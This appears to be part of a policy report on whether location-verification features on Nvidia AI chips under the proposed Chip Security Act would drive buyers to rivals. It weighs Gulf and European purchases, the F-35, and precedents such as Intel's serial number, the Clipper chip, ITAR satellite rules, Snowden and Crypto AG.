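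G42 had already changed its suppliers to satisfy Washington. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both the United States and China. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 the following April, under a security agreement that the companies had negotiated with the US and UAE governments.

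These buyers were clearly not indifferent to control. Gulf governments spend heavily on AI partly because they want national capacity of their own, and a campus run by American companies gives them less of it. They accepted because refusing would have cost them more. Huawei had reportedly offered customers in the region only a few thousand older chips. If one buyer had received 3,000, and each had a fifth of a GB300's performance, the offer would have equalled:

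3,000 ÷ 5 = 600 GB300s

That is less than 2 percent of what Washington let each company buy, and the assumed ratio is generous to Huawei.

The Gulf companies bought from Nvidia's rivals, but mainly from American ones. HUMAIN announced partnerships with AMD, Qualcomm and Groq as well as plans for up to 600,000 Nvidia chips. G42 had been buying systems from the American company Cerebras since 2023. Having more suppliers probably got them better prices, but it didn't free them from American oversight, because exports of AMD's advanced chips also need a licence.

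For this reason, the Gulf deals are better evidence about a requirement for all American vendors than about one for Nvidia alone. HUMAIN could not have avoided the conditions by ordering everything from AMD. If only Nvidia's chips came with an extra check, HUMAIN could avoid it by buying from AMD, which would be especially easy for its next order because its engineers would already know how to run both. It might then shift some purchases to AMD, even though it accepted the same burden with little objection when every supplier imposed it.

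The conditions also came with something valuable, since they made the purchases possible. Nvidia's current requirement for foreign neoclouds guarantees nobody a licence.

### European sovereignty on American chips

European governments have begun to move away from American technology, mostly in software and cloud services. Denmark's digital ministry began replacing Microsoft Office in 2025, and the German state of Schleswig-Holstein moved its email to open-source software. In January 2026 the French government said its officials would replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams with a French service by 2027.

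Fear of being cut off was one reason for this change. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped providing services to the court, but the court still decided later that year to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative. This suggests that a supplier's assurances may not help much once a customer has seen how a cut-off could happen.

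In October 2025, the European Commission published purchasing criteria for scoring how independent a cloud service is. They cover foreign laws that could apply to the provider, control over operations, and the origin of hardware and firmware. A governance feature on Nvidia's chips could lower a bidder's score under such criteria, although the American origin of AMD's chips would also count against a bidder that used them.

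When European governments bought chips for their own supercomputers, however, they mostly chose Nvidia or AMD:

| System | Country | Main AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | Germany | About 24,000 Nvidia GH200s |
| Isambard-AI | United Kingdom | 5,448 Nvidia GH200s |
| Blue Lion | Germany | Nvidia Vera Rubin |
| LUMI | Finland | AMD MI250X |
| Alice Recoque | France | AMD MI430X |
| Herder | Germany | AMD MI430X |

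Europe still relies on Nvidia's chips for AI work on JUPITER, the supercomputer Germany inaugurated in September 2025, although the machine has a separate section for European general-purpose processors from SiPearl. For such machines, sovereignty mainly means that a European institution owns and operates the computer under European law.

Timing and technical needs explain the purchases of AMD machines better than a wish to avoid tracking does. Finland's LUMI consortium chose AMD in 2020, long before the Chip Security Act. The French and German buyers chose the MI430X in 2025. It suits scientific simulations because it is fast at 64-bit arithmetic, which designers of many AI chips have neglected in favour of lower precision. Neither buyer appears to have cited tracking, and both chose about a year before Nvidia's requirement for foreign neoclouds.

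These purchases show that AMD is a realistic option for European governments. A ministry that wanted an American supercomputer without Fleet Intelligence could ask LUMI's operators how well AMD's chips work. If Nvidia remained the only company with such a check, public research centres might be among the easiest government buyers for it to lose, even though they have less to hide than defence ministries.

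US allies outside Europe have also kept buying Nvidia chips. In October 2025, when Congress was already considering the Chip Security Act, Nvidia and the South Korean government announced plans to deploy more than 260,000 Nvidia chips in the country, including up to 50,000 for government-backed computing centres. South Korea has its own AI chip start-ups, but its government, unlike China's, did not limit the use of Nvidia chips to protect domestic companies.

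The European Union is planning AI gigafactories, publicly supported data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Their tenders are a good place to look for buyers rejecting Nvidia's chips because of a location check, since buyers at that scale would have enough money at stake to study the feature and enough bargaining power to ask Nvidia to remove it.

### The F-35 comparison

The F-35, an American fighter aircraft, is an earlier case of allies worrying that Washington could control equipment they had paid for. CSIS says that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered purchases partly because of concerns about American control through embedded software, along with rising costs and a desire for autonomy. What they did afterwards gives the comparison less force:

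| Country | Position before | What it did in 2025 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Interested, but no order | Ruled out the F-35 in August in favour of European aircraft | To spend most of its new defence money in Europe |
| Portugal | Interested, but no order | Questioned the purchase in March and had chosen no replacement by the end of the year | Doubts about the predictability of the United States |
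| Switzerland | Had agreed to buy 36 | Kept the F-35 in December, but accepted fewer aircraft | A price increase |

Portugal comes closest to supporting CSIS's argument, though it had no order to cancel. Its defence minister, Nuno Melo, said that a less predictable United States might limit the use or maintenance of the aircraft or the supply of spare parts. His concern about a possible cut-off is a trust cost in the sense used here.

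Spain's decision looks more like industrial policy. The government had promised to spend in Europe most of an extra €10.5 billion for defence, and the Eurofighter gives work to Spanish factories. Distrust of Washington may have made the decision easier to justify politically.

Switzerland's dispute with the United States over its order of F-35 fighter jets was about price. The Swiss government believed it had a fixed price of about 6 billion Swiss francs, but the United States said in 2025 that the jets would cost considerably more. In December, the Swiss government decided to buy as many as its budget allowed. Earlier that year, its defence ministry had rejected rumours that the United States could remotely block the jets.

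Other governments bought more F-35s. Belgium approved a defence plan in July 2025 that included 11 additional aircraft. Britain announced that it would buy 12 F-35s that can carry American nuclear bombs instead of 12 of another version, a change that increased its dependence on the United States. Canada opened a review of its order for 88 aircraft, but it kept its commitment to the first 16 and had not cancelled the rest by the end of 2025.

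In March 2025 Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, publicly regretted helping to choose the F-35 because he thought the United States could disable the fleet by withholding spare parts. President Trump was then demanding control of Greenland, which is part of the Danish kingdom. The Danish government still announced in October that it would buy 16 more F-35s, which would bring its fleet to 43.

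A fighter should be easier to abandon than an AI chip in some ways. Governments can buy the French Rafale, the Swedish Gripen or the Eurofighter, while no European company sells a comparable chip for large training clusters. A fighter also stays in service for decades. If a buyer feared a 2 percent chance of a cut-off each year, the chance of at least one would be:

over 4 years: 1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 8%

over 30 years: 1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

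A cut-off would also be most likely to matter during a war, when governments couldn't replace the aircraft in time at any price. Several governments still bought more F-35s, which suggests that public alarm about American control often doesn't change a purchase.

In other ways, a fighter is harder to give up than Nvidia chips. Allies train together with the F-35, share spare parts, and may need it to carry American nuclear weapons. A chip buyer can switch to AMD for its next order after a few years and keep its old Nvidia cluster running. AMD is also American and its chips are close substitutes for Nvidia's, whereas a government leaving the F-35 usually has to choose a different kind of aircraft.

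F-35 buyers also had a different fear. They worried about losing the use of the aircraft, which resembles remote disabling or a refusal to supply parts and updates. They weren't choosing between two similar American jets, one of which reported its location. Their decisions are therefore better evidence of how governments weigh a possible cut-off by Washington than of whether a coarse location check would make them switch from Nvidia to AMD.

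## Earlier cases of tracking, limits and suspected backdoors

The F-35 is one of several precedents in this debate. Opponents of the Chip Security Act also cite the Clipper chip, and other cases raise the same question of how customers respond when a product may also serve someone else's interests. In two of the six cases below, Nvidia's 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining and Intel's 1999 processor serial number, one vendor put an unpopular feature in its chips and its main rival did not.

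### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia designs its GeForce graphics cards for video games, but in early 2021 miners were also buying them to earn money by doing the calculations that kept the Ethereum cryptocurrency running. The market research firm Jon Peddie Research estimated that miners and speculators bought about 700,000 high-end and midrange cards, worth around $500 million, in the first quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *700,000 GPUs Shipped to Cryptominers in the First Quarter of 2021* (2021).

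That February, Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that the software for the new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and roughly halve its speed. In May the company extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Nvidia's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* said the boxes would be labeled "Lite Hash Rate" so buyers knew which version they were getting. Nvidia offered miners a separate line of cards that could only compute.

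AMD declined to follow Nvidia in limiting crypto mining. One of its product directors, Nish Neelalojanan, said the company "will not be blocking any workload", according to HotHardware's *AMD Will Not Artificially Limit Radeon 6000 Crypto Mining Performance*. AMD had little reason to limit its new cards, since they mined slowly anyway. The RX 6800 XT managed 59 million hashes (mining calculations) a second, compared with 98 million for an RTX 3080 without a limiter.

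The May extension put two versions of the same Nvidia card on the market, with little difference between them except the limit. TechSpot (2021) compared their eBay prices in August, by which time developers had found a way to run the limited cards at about 70 percent of full mining speed:

| Card | With the limit | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 Ti | About $850 | At least $1,250 |
| RTX 3080 | $1,400 to $1,500 | More than $1,800 |

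The two versions of the RTX 3080 were equally good for games. For mining, the unlimited 3060 Ti was 43 percent faster than the limited one and cost 47 percent more. Miners therefore paid roughly in proportion to the extra speed, with little sign that they discounted the limited card further out of dislike or distrust. Gamers could buy the limited version and save hundreds of dollars. Under the break-even rule, the limit had a large direct cost for miners, none for gamers, and hardly any trust cost for either.

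Miners could also have bought from AMD. Dividing TechSpot's August prices by the mining speeds in HotHardware's article gives the price of each million hashes a second:

| Card | Price | Million hashes a second | Price per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080, unlimited | $1,800 | 98 | $18 |
| RTX 3080, limited to 70% | $1,450 | 69 | $21 |
| RTX 3080, limited to 50% | $1,450 | 49 | $30 |
| AMD RX 6700 XT | $793 | 43 | $18 |
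| AMD RX 6800 | $1,127 | 59 | $19 |
| AMD RX 6800 XT | $1,268 | 59 | $21 |

HotHardware had called AMD's cards a poor buy for miners earlier in the year. By August, AMD's cheaper cards cost about as much per unit of hash rate as an RTX 3080 without the mining limit, and less than one with it. The comparison leaves out electricity and the space for extra cards, but AMD was at least a plausible alternative.

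Even so, AMD gained little. Jon Peddie Research put Nvidia's share of graphics card shipments at 80 percent in the second quarter of 2021 (AleksandarK, in *JPR*), 78.2 percent in the third (Dow (2021), in *Graphics add-in board market reached $13.7 billion for Q3’21*) and 77.2 percent in the fourth. For that last quarter, Dow, in *Add-in board market reaches $51.8 billion in 2021*, also reports that Nvidia's shipments grew by 27.7 percent over the year and the whole market's by 29.5 percent, which implies what Nvidia's share had been a year earlier:

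77.2% × 1.295 ÷ 1.277 ≈ 78.3%

Nvidia's share thus fell by about one percentage point, or roughly 140,000 of the 13.1 million cards that vendors shipped in the quarter. In August, AMD had launched the midrange RX 6600 XT in unusually large quantities, which could explain the whole change.

Nvidia's revenue didn't suffer either. In its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results*, the company reported that gaming revenue rose 61 percent to $12.5 billion in the year to January 2022, and that nearly all its current desktop GeForce shipments had the limit. The mining-only cards did worse. TechSpot reported that they brought in $266 million in the quarter to July 2021, when Nvidia had expected $400 million. In the quarter to January 2022, they brought in $24 million.

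All these figures are less informative because graphics cards were in severe shortage. AMD's cards were selling on eBay for about 90 percent above their list prices, so AMD had few available for buyers leaving Nvidia, and Nvidia had other customers waiting for any card a miner refused. Nvidia also wanted miners to stop buying its RTX 30-series cards. It removed the limit in October 2022, about a month after Ethereum stopped using mining, and PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) notes that miners had found ways around most of it by then.

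The mining limit resembles the Nvidia-only case in that the buyers who minded it most could avoid it without leaving Nvidia. They paid extra for older stock, much as an AI developer might now rent Nvidia chips from an American cloud company that doesn't have to use Fleet Intelligence. But the limit sent no information to anyone and no government backed it, so it offers almost no guidance on how a ministry or a bank would behave.

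### Intel's processor serial number

In January 1999, Intel announced that its new Pentium III processor would contain a unique number that software could read. The number was meant to make online transactions safer and help companies keep track of their computers.

On 25 January three privacy groups, Junkbusters, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Privacy International, called for a boycott. They warned that the number would let others follow people's activity online without their knowledge. Intel changed the default setting the same day so that the chip would not transmit the number, but the groups continued the boycott while they studied the change, according to CNN Money's *Intel reacts to privacy issue* (1999). By March IBM, Dell, Gateway and Compaq had said they would disable the number in the PCs they sold (Anonymous, *Computer Makers Join Forces on Privacy Problem*, 1999).

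AMD was slow to exploit Intel's trouble. The Register's *AMD appears to waver over chip security ID* (1999) quotes a statement in which AMD said it was concerned about privacy but understood the case for better security, and was "evaluating the alternatives". AMD never added a serial number, so buyers concerned about privacy did have an alternative. For most of 1999, though, AMD had nothing to match Intel's fastest chips. Its first real competitor to the Pentium III, the Athlon, reached the market in the third quarter, when AMD shipped only 200,000.

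There is no sign of the boycott in the sales figures. In July, Intel's *Revenue Up 14% and EPS Up 55% from Second Quarter 1998* (1999) described the Pentium III as on course to be the company's fastest-growing processor ever. Intel's revenue for the year rose 12 percent to $29.4 billion, and Intel (2000) reported record processor shipments in the final quarter. Slater (2000), in *PC Processor Competition Consolidates*, gives the worldwide shares of PC processors:

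| Company | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 76.7% | 79.0% |
| AMD | 11.4% | 13.4% |
| Cyrix | 7.3% | 3.2% |

Intel's total share is a poor test, because it includes the cheap Celeron, which had no serial number. Intel cut the Celeron's price and raised its speed early in the year, and Intel's share of sales in American shops rose from below 35 percent to above 60 percent by August. The top of the market is a better test, because buyers there could have stayed with the older Pentium II, whose desktop version also lacked the number. They moved quickly to the Pentium III, which Slater attributes to higher clock speeds and aggressive pricing. These buyers accepted a feature that they could switch off, or that Dell had already switched off for them, in return for a faster computer.

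AMD's gain of two points has better explanations than privacy. Cyrix was collapsing, and the Athlon was selling on speed.

The Chinese government took the serial number more seriously. *The Wolf Has Come* (Cao, 1999), an article in the Chinese army's newspaper, reported that the information ministry had told computer makers to disable the number, and that government agencies, banks and telecommunications companies had to make sure it was disabled when they bought Pentium III machines. Even with the number disabled, a government computer with the chip could not connect directly to the internet. An Intel spokesman told Tech Monitor that, as far as he knew, the company could still sell such machines to the Chinese government with the number switched off.

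In 2025 Beijing raised a similar complaint about Nvidia's H20, but this time officials discouraged companies from buying the chip, rather than restricting how agencies used it as they had with Intel's chip in 1999. China had no processor industry to protect in 1999, and its computers mostly ran on Intel chips.

Intel left the serial number out of its next processor, code-named Willamette. An Intel source told McCullagh (2000), in *Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette chip*, that the security gains "were not sufficient to overcome the bad rep it would give us". Publicly, in The Register's *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (2000), the company denied that privacy groups had forced the decision and said newer technologies did the job better, though a spokesman admitted to "an element of negativity". Microsoft said it had never used the number and knew of no software company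 that had.

Both accounts can be true, because even mild damage to a company's reputation is reason enough to drop a feature that hardly anyone uses. Intel therefore withdrew the number even though it had not lost measurable sales. Nvidia has a stronger reason to keep Fleet Intelligence, because it may need the feature to show the US government that foreign neoclouds are not passing chips to smugglers.

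### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let the government decrypt them with legal authorisation. The National Security Agency designed it. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy. At the start of a call, the chip transmitted a block of data, the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. Authorised investigators could obtain both halves of the chip's key, use them to recover the call's key and decrypt the conversation.

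Buying the Clipper chip was voluntary, and sales were low. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that only one commercial phone product ever included the chip, an AT&T device that cost more than $1,000. The federal government ordered about 9,000 to get the market started, and total sales probably stayed below 20,000, so private customers bought perhaps a few thousand. They could instead choose products without government access, including other versions of AT&T's device, foreign encryption products and the free program PGP.

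The market for encrypted phones was tiny with or without Clipper, so the result is not as clear a rejection as it looks. CSIS says that European and Asian companies began offering rival products marketed on privacy and sovereignty, while American companies suffered commercial losses. It gives no figures for those losses or for the rivals' sales. The United States also restricted exports of strong encryption throughout this period, which makes Clipper's effect hard to isolate. A foreign bank that wanted strong encryption often could not buy it from an American company, even if it had no objection to Clipper.

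The Center also cites the flaw that an AT&T researcher, Matt Blaze, found in 1994, and describes it as allowing unauthorised access through the backdoor. Blaze had in fact found a way for users to keep the government out. The receiving chip checked the access field with a 16-bit checksum, so a random fake would pass about once in 65,536 attempts. At 38 milliseconds per attempt, finding one took on average:

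65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 42 minutes

A patient user could then make encrypted calls that investigators could not unlock. That user is more like a smuggler fooling a location check than a hacker breaking into a data centre, so the case is better evidence that a governance feature might not work than that it would expose honest buyers to attack.

CAIS Action Fund rejects the comparison with Clipper because location checks cannot read a customer's data, they need no new hardware, and companies would run them openly, whereas Clipper relied on a secret algorithm. The point about data is by far the strongest. Clipper compromised the secrecy that people buy an encrypted phone for, while a location check doesn't affect the computation that people buy an AI chip for. The lack of new hardware matters less, since a wary buyer cares about what the code can do, not where it runs. Company control is also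 less complete than the group suggests, because Huizenga's text would let Commerce keep its own record of exported chips.

The comparison with Clipper would be fairer for workload verification, which would tell an outsider something about what the customer is doing.

### Satellites and American export rules

The satellite case involved export rules rather than a product feature. In the late 1990s Congress investigated whether American satellite makers had helped China improve its rockets while using them for launches. It responded by putting commercial communications satellites back under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the rules for exporting weapons, from March 1999. American companies then needed State Department approval to export a satellite, and often to discuss its technical details with a foreign customer or insurer. The rules also applied to American parts in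 satellites that other countries built.

Buyers had good alternatives in Europe, mainly Astrium and the French company Alcatel Space, which later became Thales Alenia Space. By one widely quoted estimate, the American share of the market fell from an average of 83 percent before 1999 to about 50 percent by 2008. Industry revenue figures show a smaller drop, from a little over 60 percent in the late 1990s to a little over 40 percent in the mid-2000s.

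Alcatel also began to sell satellites with no ITAR-controlled parts. It advertised them as "ITAR-free", which is the nearest historical equivalent to the "tracking-free" chips that ITI has predicted. The first, Apstar 6, went into orbit in 2005 for a Hong Kong company, and others followed for customers in China, Indonesia and Europe. Besides avoiding paperwork, these buyers could use China's cheap rockets, which American law in effect closed to satellites with American parts.

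Few customers took up the offer. Fewer than ten ITAR-free satellites had reached orbit by the end of 2012. If operators worldwide ordered about 20 large communications satellites a year over those eight years, the ITAR-free ones made up at most:

10 ÷ (20 × 8) ≈ 6%

Most of the satellites that Europeans sold still contained American parts and needed some American approvals. The "ITAR-free" label was also unreliable. In 2013 the American supplier Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million over export violations, which included sales of controlled parts that ended up in satellites with that label, and Thales Alenia Space gave up its ITAR-free line. A European AI chip sold as free of American control could also turn out to be subject to it, because much of the industry depends on American design software.

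American satellite makers blamed the export rules for their losses, and some purchasing decisions support that claim. The contractor for Canada's Radarsat-2 replaced an American supplier of the satellite's main structure with an Italian one because of trouble getting American approvals. In a later Commerce Department survey, American space companies estimated that the rules had cost them $1 billion to $2 billion in sales from 2009 to 2012. Those companies wanted looser rules, however, and nobody could check their estimates.

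The export rules very probably drove away some customers, but the fall in American companies' market share overstates how many, because other events also contributed to it. American companies had built most of the large satellite constellations of the late 1990s, such as Iridium, which made their earlier share unusually high. Demand collapsed when the telecoms bubble burst. European manufacturers merged and improved, while several of Boeing's new satellites lost power because of faulty solar panels.

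In a January 2013 law, Congress allowed most commercial satellites to return to ordinary export controls, and the change took effect the following year.

The burden on satellite buyers was slow and uncertain approval, which could hold up a project worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The nearest equivalent for the Malaysian cloud company is the November 2026 licensing rule, which applies to AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's. A daily ping would be a much smaller nuisance than waiting for approval.

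### The Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents showing that the agency collected data from large American internet companies. The leak gave foreign customers evidence that the US government could read what they stored with American providers.

That August the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated that American cloud companies would lose $21.5 billion to $35 billion over three years. The lower estimate was based on losing about 10 percent of the foreign market to competitors, and the higher one on losing 20 percent. An analyst at the research firm Forrester thought the damage to the wider industry could reach $180 billion by 2016.

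Amazon's cloud business, the largest, instead grew almost fourfold over those years:

| Year | Revenue of Amazon Web Services |
|---|---|
| 2013 | $3.1 billion |
| 2014 | $4.6 billion |
| 2015 | $7.9 billion |
| 2016 | $12.2 billion |

This doesn't prove the forecasts were wrong, because the total includes American customers and Amazon might have grown even faster without Snowden. Market shares in Europe are better evidence. If customers had moved to local companies for privacy, those companies should have gained market share, but European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from more than a quarter in 2017 to about 15 percent by 2022.

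The American companies offered more services at a larger scale, and concessions such as building more data centres in Europe let nervous customers stay. Microsoft went furthest, opening a German cloud in 2016 in which a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary controlled access to customers' data, so that Microsoft could not hand it over by itself. The service cost more than Microsoft's ordinary cloud and had fewer features. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers in 2018 and closed it in 2021. Most German customers were evidently unwilling to pay much extra for an independent local operator, which some proposals recommend for location checks.

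Some governments did leave American suppliers. In June 2014 Germany, citing the surveillance revelations, announced that it would end a contract with the American company Verizon for government network services and that Deutsche Telekom would take over. This is the kind of loss that opponents of the Chip Security Act predict, because the German government feared that the content of its communications would be exposed and had a capable local supplier.

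Makers of network equipment reported clearer damage than cloud companies did. In November 2013 Cisco said its orders had fallen by 18 percent in China, 25 percent in Brazil and 30 percent in Russia. Its chief executive, John Chambers, blamed the disclosures for hesitation among Chinese customers but not for most of the decline, which came during a slump in many emerging economies. In May 2014 a leaked photograph showed agency staff opening a Cisco package to plant a surveillance device. China's central government had 60 Cisco products on its approved purchasing list in 2012 and none by late 2014.

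Huawei could supply comparable routers, so Chinese agencies gave up little by dropping Cisco. Beijing also had motives besides distrust. It wanted to support domestic companies, and a US congressional committee had urged American firms in 2012 not to buy from Huawei. As with the H20, distrust and industrial policy both favored avoiding the American product, and we can't tell from the purchasing list how much each mattered.

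### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments. According to the Daily Herald, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it from 1970, and American officials controlled nearly everything from its hiring to its algorithms, which they weakened. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) revealed that the CIA had read the messages of allies and adversaries this way for decades. Its customers included the South American dictatorships that cooperated in hunting down their opponents, according to the National Security Archive's *Operation Condor Countries Used Crypto AG Devices* (2020).

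For most of Crypto AG's life, its customers could only suspect a backdoor, because the company did not announce one. Around 1980, Argentina became worried about its machines, but it remained a customer after Crypto AG's chief executive travelled there and modified one.

The most serious alarm came in 1992, when Iran arrested Hans Buehler, a Crypto AG salesman who knew nothing of the secret. Iranian officials were convinced that their machines were compromised, and they interrogated him for nine months, the National Security Archive reports. German intelligence sold its stake to the CIA in 1993, after a falling-out that the affair had made worse. Buehler went home and told the press about his suspicions.

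Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia then reportedly cancelled or suspended their contracts. Crypto AG sold to more than 120 countries over its lifetime, so most customers evidently did not react so strongly. But The News International's *The intelligence coup of the century* lists eight countries as the company's largest customers in 1981, and three of them, Saudi Arabia, Italy and Indonesia, were among those that cancelled or suspended contracts.

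Iran, the customer with the strongest suspicions, reportedly resumed buying almost immediately. Nobody has fully explained why, but Iran may have lacked a supplier it trusted more, or decided it had found no proof.

Governments could buy cipher machines from Crypto AG's rivals, but they could not easily tell whether those machines were safer. One obvious alternative was Omnisec, another Swiss company, and in 2020 the Swiss broadcaster SRF reported that Omnisec had sold manipulated machines too. A customer that left Crypto AG to escape American spying could still have been exposed to it. Buyers have less reason to switch when they cannot inspect a rival's product, and a ministry choosing between Nvidia's, AMD's and Huawei's firmware would face the same difficulty.

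Crypto AG survived until 2018, and cheap encryption software probably did it more harm in its last decades than the Buehler affair.

### The conditions for defection

| Case | Comparable rival without it | Outsider could read content | Legal burden beyond the feature | What buyers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's mining limit | Yes, but in short supply | No | None | Nvidia lost about 1 point of market share, and miners paid extra for unlimited Nvidia cards |
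| Intel's serial number | Only from late 1999 for fast PCs | No | Little, except in China | Intel gained 2.3 points |
| Clipper chip | Yes | Yes | Existing export limits on encryption | Very few private customers bought it |
| US satellite rules | Yes | No | Heavy | The US share fell by roughly 20 to 33 points, partly for other reasons |
| Snowden and cloud services | Only partly | Yes | Some, from data-protection rules | Most stayed, and some governments left |
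| Snowden and network equipment | Yes, in China | Yes | Chinese purchasing policy | China's central government dropped Cisco |
| Crypto AG | Yes, but hard to verify | Yes | None | At least five governments cancelled or suspended contracts, while Iran stayed |

Customers left in significant numbers only where they could get something about as good elsewhere, so a comparable rival comes closest to being a necessary condition. The failed forecasts about cloud services show how much a weak alternative protects the incumbent. But a comparable rival was not enough by itself. AMD cards offered miners a similar price per hash, and miners mostly didn't buy them, or couldn't get them.

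When buyers did leave, a second condition was usually present. With Clipper, Cisco, Verizon and Crypto AG, they had reason to think an outsider could read their communications. With satellites, export rules caused delays that buyers could reduce by choosing a European supplier. Neither the mining limit nor the serial number involved access to content or a heavy legal burden, and neither caused a visible loss of sales.

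In most of the clear cases where customers left a supplier over spying, the customers were governments. Governments have more secrets than ordinary customers, and can often pay more or accept a weaker product for political reasons. Private customers complained about Intel and the cloud companies but kept buying from them.

Seven cases are too few for statistics, and people tend to remember the episodes that became scandals. Two of the outcomes also depended on how the vendors responded. Intel switched off its serial number before most customers had to decide whether to leave, and American cloud companies built data centres in Europe. More buyers might have left if the vendors had not taken these steps.

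If only Nvidia's chips had a location check, a company that mainly serves finished models would have a comparable rival to turn to, because AMD's chips are often good enough for that work. The check would not give anyone access to content, and it would add a legal burden only if failing it could delay a licence or start an investigation for Nvidia's customers but not for AMD's.
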